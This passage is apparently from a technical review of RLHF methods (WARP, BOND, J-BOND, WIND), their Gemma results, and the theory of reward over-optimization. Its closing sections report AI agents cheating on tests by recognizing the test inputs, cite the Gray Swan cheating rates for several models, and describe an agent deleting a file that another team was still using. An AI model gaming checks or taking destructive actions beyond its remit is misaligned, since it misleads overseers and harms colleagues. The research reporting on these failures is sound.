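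They then ran five rounds with two policies each and compared the results with models from Mistral, a French AI company. The table shows average preference scores. An answer scored 1.5 if it was much better than the other model's, 1 if better, 0.5 if slightly better and 0 if tied. Worse answers received the corresponding negative scores.

| Policy | vs. Mixtral 8x7B | vs. Mistral 7B v2 | vs. Mistral 7B v1 |
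|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| REINFORCE with EMA anchor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

A single run with a moving anchor only equaled the Gemma 1.1 release. The first round of merging added between 0.05 and 0.07 to each score, and later rounds added less, with no gain after the third. By the end of round 3, WARP had used 46,000 training steps over six runs, about five times as many as a standard run of 9,000. The table has no single run with that much training, so it is unclear from the table how much of the later improvement came from merging and how much from extra compute. The finished model takes no more compute to run than any other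 Gemma 7B.

The round 3 model also beat Gemma 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks the researchers tried. The largest gain was on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), from 55.6 to 66.8. Scores rose from 25.6 to 31.0 on MATH (competition problems), from 39.0 to 45.4 and from 46.9 to 50.0 on two coding tests, and from 53.1 to 58.8 on a set of difficult reasoning questions. The smallest gain was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 56.4 to 57.6. These comparisons are between two finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of merging.

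### Reward without a control

Unlike the WARM experiments, the WARP experiments had no control reward, because Ramé and colleagues trained against the largest reward model available to them and had nothing stronger to check it with. Every reward in their reward-KL curves is therefore a proxy reward. The KL-penalty runs of Gao and colleagues showed that such a curve can improve with no gain in gold reward, so a better curve is not evidence of less reward hacking, and may even mean that the policy has found a more efficient way to hack. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model is accurate only close to the SFT model, and give this as their reason for reporting other measures.

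Those other measures are worth something. A policy that had merely learned to please the reward model would be unlikely to solve more mathematics problems, and the benchmark gains are good evidence that WARP did not damage the model's general abilities. The preference scores bear more directly on the quality of conversation, but for that procedure the researchers cite work on using language models as judges, and a judge may share the reward model's taste for, say, long answers. (An appendix does examine a possible length bias in WARP and a way to fix it.)

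The curve of proxy reward against KL divergence improved in every round, although by less each time, but the preference scores in the table stayed flat or fell by 0.01 or 0.02 in the last two rounds. This could be early over-optimization or random variation around a plateau, and the differences are too small to tell which.

### Can a small KL divergence hide reward hacking?

WARP's results would be more reassuring if staying close to the SFT model limited how much a policy could hack its reward. Whether it does depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), with a > 0, as t grows.

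With heavy tails, a policy can earn as much proxy reward as it likes at almost no KL divergence. It gives ordinary answers nearly all the time and, with probability c/t, an answer whose error exceeds t. That raises the average proxy reward by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(X > t)]

where P(X > t) is the probability of such an error under the original model. Take c = 10 and suppose this probability is 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the policy gives a wildly overrated answer 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 answers, at 0.0003 nats. If the probability is e^(−t) instead, the same gain costs about 10 nats in both cases, because extreme errors are then so rare that making them more common is expensive.

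On a plot of reward against KL divergence, the heavy-tailed policy would appear in the top left corner, the best possible position, even though its true quality would be no better than that of the model it started from. The authors call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The outcome is better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The optimal policy weights each answer by exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so training favors high-value answers as strongly as it would without errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the possible values are unbounded above.

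They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts, but were ambiguous for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

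So these reward models seem to have light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the tails of the total reward are only indirect evidence about the tails of the error. The other condition, that error is independent of quality, almost certainly fails. If light-tailed errors were independent of quality, weakening the penalty would not make answers worse, but Gao and colleagues found that over-optimized answers do get worse. Kwa and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to dependence between error and quality. They give an example in which the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality but noisy only for middling answers. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors, and selecting for a high score eventually brings no improvement.

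They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. The light tails are mildly reassuring for WARP, because they make it unlikely that its low-KL models get their reward from a few extremely overrated answers. The models could still hack the reward in the ordinary way, by making every answer a little longer or more flattering.

### Later work on anchors

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes the control test that WARP lacks, for a method closely related to WARP's first stage. It compares resetting the anchor with keeping it fixed and gradually loosening the penalty, and resetting achieved higher gold reward. The loosened penalty was β/i in round i, which in theory leads to the same optimal policy as resetting. The proposed explanation is that a recent anchor keeps the policy near answers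 that the reward model has so far judged well, whereas a weak penalty toward a distant anchor does not. This result supports the idea that a moving anchor does more than loosen the penalty, at least before training converges.

The same work trained Pythia 1B on summarization for 1,500 steps and varied the time between resets. Longer intervals gave more gold reward at a given KL divergence. In an EMA with μ = 0.01, old weights lose their influence quickly relative to a 9,000-step run. A slower EMA might therefore have worked better for WARP, but nobody has tested this against a gold model.

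Some researchers who train models to reason propose the opposite, dropping the KL penalty altogether. They argue that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) responds that this argument mostly suits base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. It kept the penalty for a fine-tuned starting model, but the penalty gradually came to dominate the training objective until the policy hardly changed. Periodically replacing the anchor with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer fixed this. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trains models to reason in a new language, performance dropped substantially when both the resets and the penalty were removed, but the experiment can't show which one mattered.

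According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the anchor is still typically a frozen copy of the model from just after supervised fine-tuning. Unlike a moving anchor, a fixed one preserves a record of the model's original behavior. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trains over several rounds but always penalizes distance from the initial model, and only on tokens that the reward neither favors nor discourages. It also trains the policy to imitate the initial model's answers to general prompts. WARP limits the distance by pulling the weights back toward the start after each round, which leaves the policy free to move during training.

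## Imitating best-of-N sampling (BOND), and the methods' use in Gemma

WARM and WARP keep the usual goal of reinforcement learning, a high average score. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025), short for best-of-N distillation, instead trains the policy to imitate best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N works well without any training, but it requires generating and scoring N answers for every one that a user sees. BOND moves this extra work into training, so the finished model generates only one answer.

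### The best-of-N distribution

The first step is to work out how likely best-of-N is to return each answer. The density behind the KL formula for best-of-N already gives this. Let p be an answer's quantile, the probability that a random answer from the SFT model scores no higher. All N draws land at or below p with probability p^N, and the derivative of p^N is the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the answer's probability:

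N · p^(N−1)

For N = 4, the factor is about 2.9 at the 90th percentile, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at the 10th percentile. Answers above roughly the 63rd percentile become more likely, but none becomes more than four times as likely.

This formula treats rewards as continuous, but a language model can draw the same answer twice. To account for this, Sessa and colleagues derive an exact formula that replaces the leading N with a correction factor between 1 and N. The factor is 1 for the worst possible answer, which best-of-N returns only if every draw produces it, and close to N for good answers that the model rarely repeats. The correction made little difference in their experiments.

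### A reward based on rank

Best-of-N also turns out to be the exact solution of an ordinary RLHF problem, in which the optimal policy reweights answers by exp(r/β). If the reward is r = log p and the penalty weight is β = 1/(N − 1), then

exp(r/β) = exp((N − 1) · log p) = p^(N−1)

This is the best-of-N factor without the constant N, which the rescaling restores. Choosing N is therefore the same as choosing a penalty weight, which is 1/3 for N = 4 and about 0.001 for N = 1,000.

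Only the ranking of the reward model's scores now matters, so the top answer counts the same whether it scores 1,000 or just above the rest. The logarithm also makes avoiding bad answers more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises log p by 2.3, while moving from the 90th to the 99th raises it by less than 0.1.

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two properties make BOND more resistant to reward hacking than standard RLHF. They did not test this, and doing so would have required a gold or control reward. The conjecture has some merit because log p can never exceed zero, so a policy cannot raise its average reward with a few wildly overrated answers. Kwa and colleagues described that danger for heavy-tailed errors.

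But if the proxy reward model ranks responses wrongly, BOND still trains the policy to copy that ranking. In the riddle from the scaling-law experiments, the proxy ranked the tornado above the sponge, so a policy that imitated best-of-100 would learn to prefer the tornado. A policy that imitated best-of-N perfectly would also follow the best-of-N curve that Gao and colleagues measured, on which gold reward eventually falls. Sessa and colleagues note that too large an N leads to over-optimization.

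### Matching the distribution

KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how far the policy is from best-of-N. The forward divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), is large when the policy rarely gives answers that best-of-N often returns. Developers can reduce it by fine-tuning the policy on answers that best-of-N selects. The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), is large when the policy often gives answers that best-of-N rarely returns. Reducing it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with log p as the reward.

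Suppose best-of-N returns short good answers and long good answers equally often, and bad answers 0.1% of the time. A policy that gives bad answers half the time and splits the rest evenly has a forward divergence of about 0.7 nats and a backward divergence of about 2.8. These values are swapped for a policy that gives short good answers 99.8% of the time, and long good answers and bad answers 0.1% of the time each. The forward divergence therefore penalizes bad answers only lightly, and the backward divergence does the same for a loss of variety. BOND minimizes a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence, usually with equal weights.

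The researchers tried this on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries, using a T5 policy and a T5 reward model that checks whether a summary follows from its article. To estimate p, they drew 16 summaries per article from the SFT model and counted how many scored no higher than the policy's summary. With N at 4, 8 and 16, weighting the forward and backward divergences equally reduced both, while training on only one left the other higher. The policy's summaries also ranked about as high as with the backward divergence alone, and higher than with the forward one alone.

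### Ten rounds of best-of-2

When N is large, drawing N answers for every training example takes a lot of compute, and raising p to the power N − 1 greatly magnifies small errors in p. If an answer's true quantile is 0.99 and the estimate is 1, its weight is 1% too high for N = 2 but about 23,000 times what it should be for N = 1,000.

Iteration avoids both problems. Taking the best of two answers that are each the best of two gives the best of four. So a developer can train the policy to imitate best-of-2, make the result the new anchor, and repeat. If the policy learns each round perfectly, ten rounds amount to best-of-1,024, with only two draws at a time.

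On XSum, policies trained toward a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16 soon stopped improving, while iterated policies kept gaining reward. The reward-KL trade-off was essentially the same for both, so iteration made large values of N practical without making the reward more reliable. Iteration also removes the fixed target, so the policy keeps moving toward larger N until training stops.

### J-BOND

The practical algorithm, J-BOND, generates just three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. It combines four elements:

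- Fine-tuning on the better of the two anchor answers reduces the forward divergence.
- The policy's own answer receives a reward of −log 16, about −2.8, if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with this reward and a KL penalty toward the anchor reduces the backward divergence.
- An optional extra KL penalty slows the policy's movement away from the anchor.
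- The anchor is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, as in WARP.

The number 16 comes from a calibration at the median. A median answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −¼ · log 16 = −log 2, which equals log p at p = ½. In general the average reward is −log 16 · (1 − p)². At the 10th percentile this gives −2.25, close to the ideal −2.30. At the 1st percentile it gives −2.72 against an ideal of −4.61, so the approximation is too lenient on the very worst answers. (The published pseudocode gives the optional penalty the wrong sign relative to the other terms. Followed literally, it would push the policy away from the anchor.)

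Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on Gemma 2B and 7B with conversation prompts and a large reward model. The moving-average anchor led to the same reward at a much lower KL divergence than an anchor replaced every 50 steps. The optional penalty slowed training but improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and equal weights on the two divergences worked best.

They then compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Gemma 7B, running REINFORCE with KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward than all four runs at a given KL divergence, and it did not require choosing a penalty weight in advance. The next table compares the best checkpoints of each method. The first three rows are average preference scores against Mistral's models, judged by Google's Gemini on the same scale as for WARP. The other rows are percentages of correct answers.

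| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| vs. Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| vs. Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| vs. Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but the preference scores differ by only 0.01 to 0.03. Part of J-BOND's advantage may come from its moving anchor, which these REINFORCE runs lacked. In the WARP experiments, REINFORCE with a moving anchor almost exactly matched J-BOND's scores against the same three models. The two sets of experiments may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. As with WARP, the reward curves show only proxy reward.

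### A cheaper alternative

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) object that iterative BOND takes too much compute because every round requires several samples per prompt. This objection applies more strongly to the general method, which used 16 samples in the XSum experiments, than to J-BOND, which uses three.

They also show that repeated best-of-N sampling converges to an equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to give the higher-scoring answer. Without a constraint, the policy ends up giving only the answers that the reward model scores highest, whatever their true quality. Mixing in some of the original policy at each round leads to a less extreme equilibrium. J-BOND doesn't permanently pull the policy back toward the original, because its KL terms all refer to an anchor that moves with the policy.

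Their own method, WIND (win rate dominance), is designed to reach a similar equilibrium more directly. It draws two answers per prompt from the current policy, and a preference model judges which is better. Training then raises the probability of answers in proportion to the exponential of their estimated chance of winning, with a pull back toward the original model. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the ideal one, up to an error that includes 2δ/β, where δ is the preference model's largest error and β is the strength of the pull. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, this term allows a gap of 1 nat that extra samples can't remove.

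They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations with WIND, a variant of J-BOND, and SPPO, an earlier method based on self-play. The table gives the results after the third iteration.

| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

HellaSwag tests common sense, and MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 scores out of 10. WIND also took less time to run, mainly because it generated fewer samples. Yang and colleagues say the J-BOND variant got worse over the iterations on all three conventional benchmarks, but their figures show a decline only on HellaSwag, from 77.70 to 77.36. Most of the differences are small, and they compared WIND with their own adaptation of J-BOND, so the speed advantage is more convincing than the difference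 in quality.

### Over-optimization in best-of-N since 2025

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) confirms that best-of-N itself can over-optimize. It tests this on GSM8K, where every problem has a known answer, so accuracy can stand in for true quality without a gold model. With standard best-of-N, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. This is a problem for BOND, because a policy that imitated best-of-N at a large N would also reproduce its lower accuracy.

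The proposed remedy, "caution", adapts pessimism, a reinforcement learning principle in which an agent lowers its value estimates where they are less reliable. With caution, accuracy kept improving as N increased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a different remedy, Soft Best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random but favors those with higher scores. A developer can set this preference anywhere from ordinary sampling to always taking the top answer. Both remedies change how a system selects answers after training. BOND could in principle imitate a more cautious selection rule, but the published algorithm imitates ordinary best-of-N.

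### What Google has reported about Gemma

Google has used all three methods in released models. According to the preprint of *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B, two sizes of RecurrentGemma, and CodeGemma 1.1, though the conference version omits this. The Gemma 1.1 model that WARP outperformed was therefore trained with J-BOND, but that comparison was not a controlled test of the two methods.

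Gemma 3 combined BOND, WARM and WARP. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), its post-training consisted mainly of distillation, in which the model learned from a larger instruction-tuned teacher, and reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of the three methods. The report's description of these techniques doesn't explain the improvements. Some of the rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, and others came from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems.

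The resulting 27B model scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, against 1220 for Gemma 2 27B. The score on MATH rose from 55.6 to 89.0. These gains can't be attributed to the three methods, because Google also changed the pre-training data, the architecture, the distillation and the rewards. The ablations, which remove or vary one component at a time, cover architecture and vision but don't compare Gemma 3 with and without WARM, WARP or BOND.

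The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes a post-training approach "similar" to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Its instruction-tuning section doesn't mention any of the three methods. Google may still use them, but the word "similar" is weak evidence that it uses any particular one.

### Rewards from tests and checked answers

In Gemma 3, WARM could help with tasks that depend on human preferences, but not with those scored by code execution or checked answers. WARM averages the weights of learned reward models, and a program that checks an answer has no weights to average. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only prompts with a programmatic correctness check, so that the developers did not have to train a reward model and deal with its noise.

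WARP works with any source of reward because it averages policies and anchors. But its published experiments used a learned reward model, so they don't show how well merging works with rewards from automatic checks.

BOND requires only a ranking of answers, and a pass/fail check provides a crude one. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, best-of-4 with a reliable check solves it 59% of the time, which gives the policy better answers to imitate. If the model never solves the problem, or always does, best-of-N offers no improvement. A hard problem provides even less information to J-BOND. A wrong answer receives the penalty only if both anchor answers are right, which happens 4% of the time at a 20% success rate. Both are wrong 64% of the time, and the algorithm as published would then fine-tune the policy on one of them. The improved version in Gemma 3 may handle such ties differently.

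An automatic check can also be a flawed proxy, since a program may pass every test by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's submission. The experiments tested finished models, so they don't show how training changes behavior. But training that rewarded every passing program would reinforce this kind of cheating, and averaging reward models could not correct it because the fault would be in the tests.

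### Cheating by current agents

The latest figures for Google's models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of its safety tests. It lists a cheating rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs in the same tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%.

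Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. Such behavior may have little to do with errors in a learned reward model. No source links these rates to WARM, WARP or BOND, and the Gemma reports don't establish whether Google used the methods to train either Gemini model.
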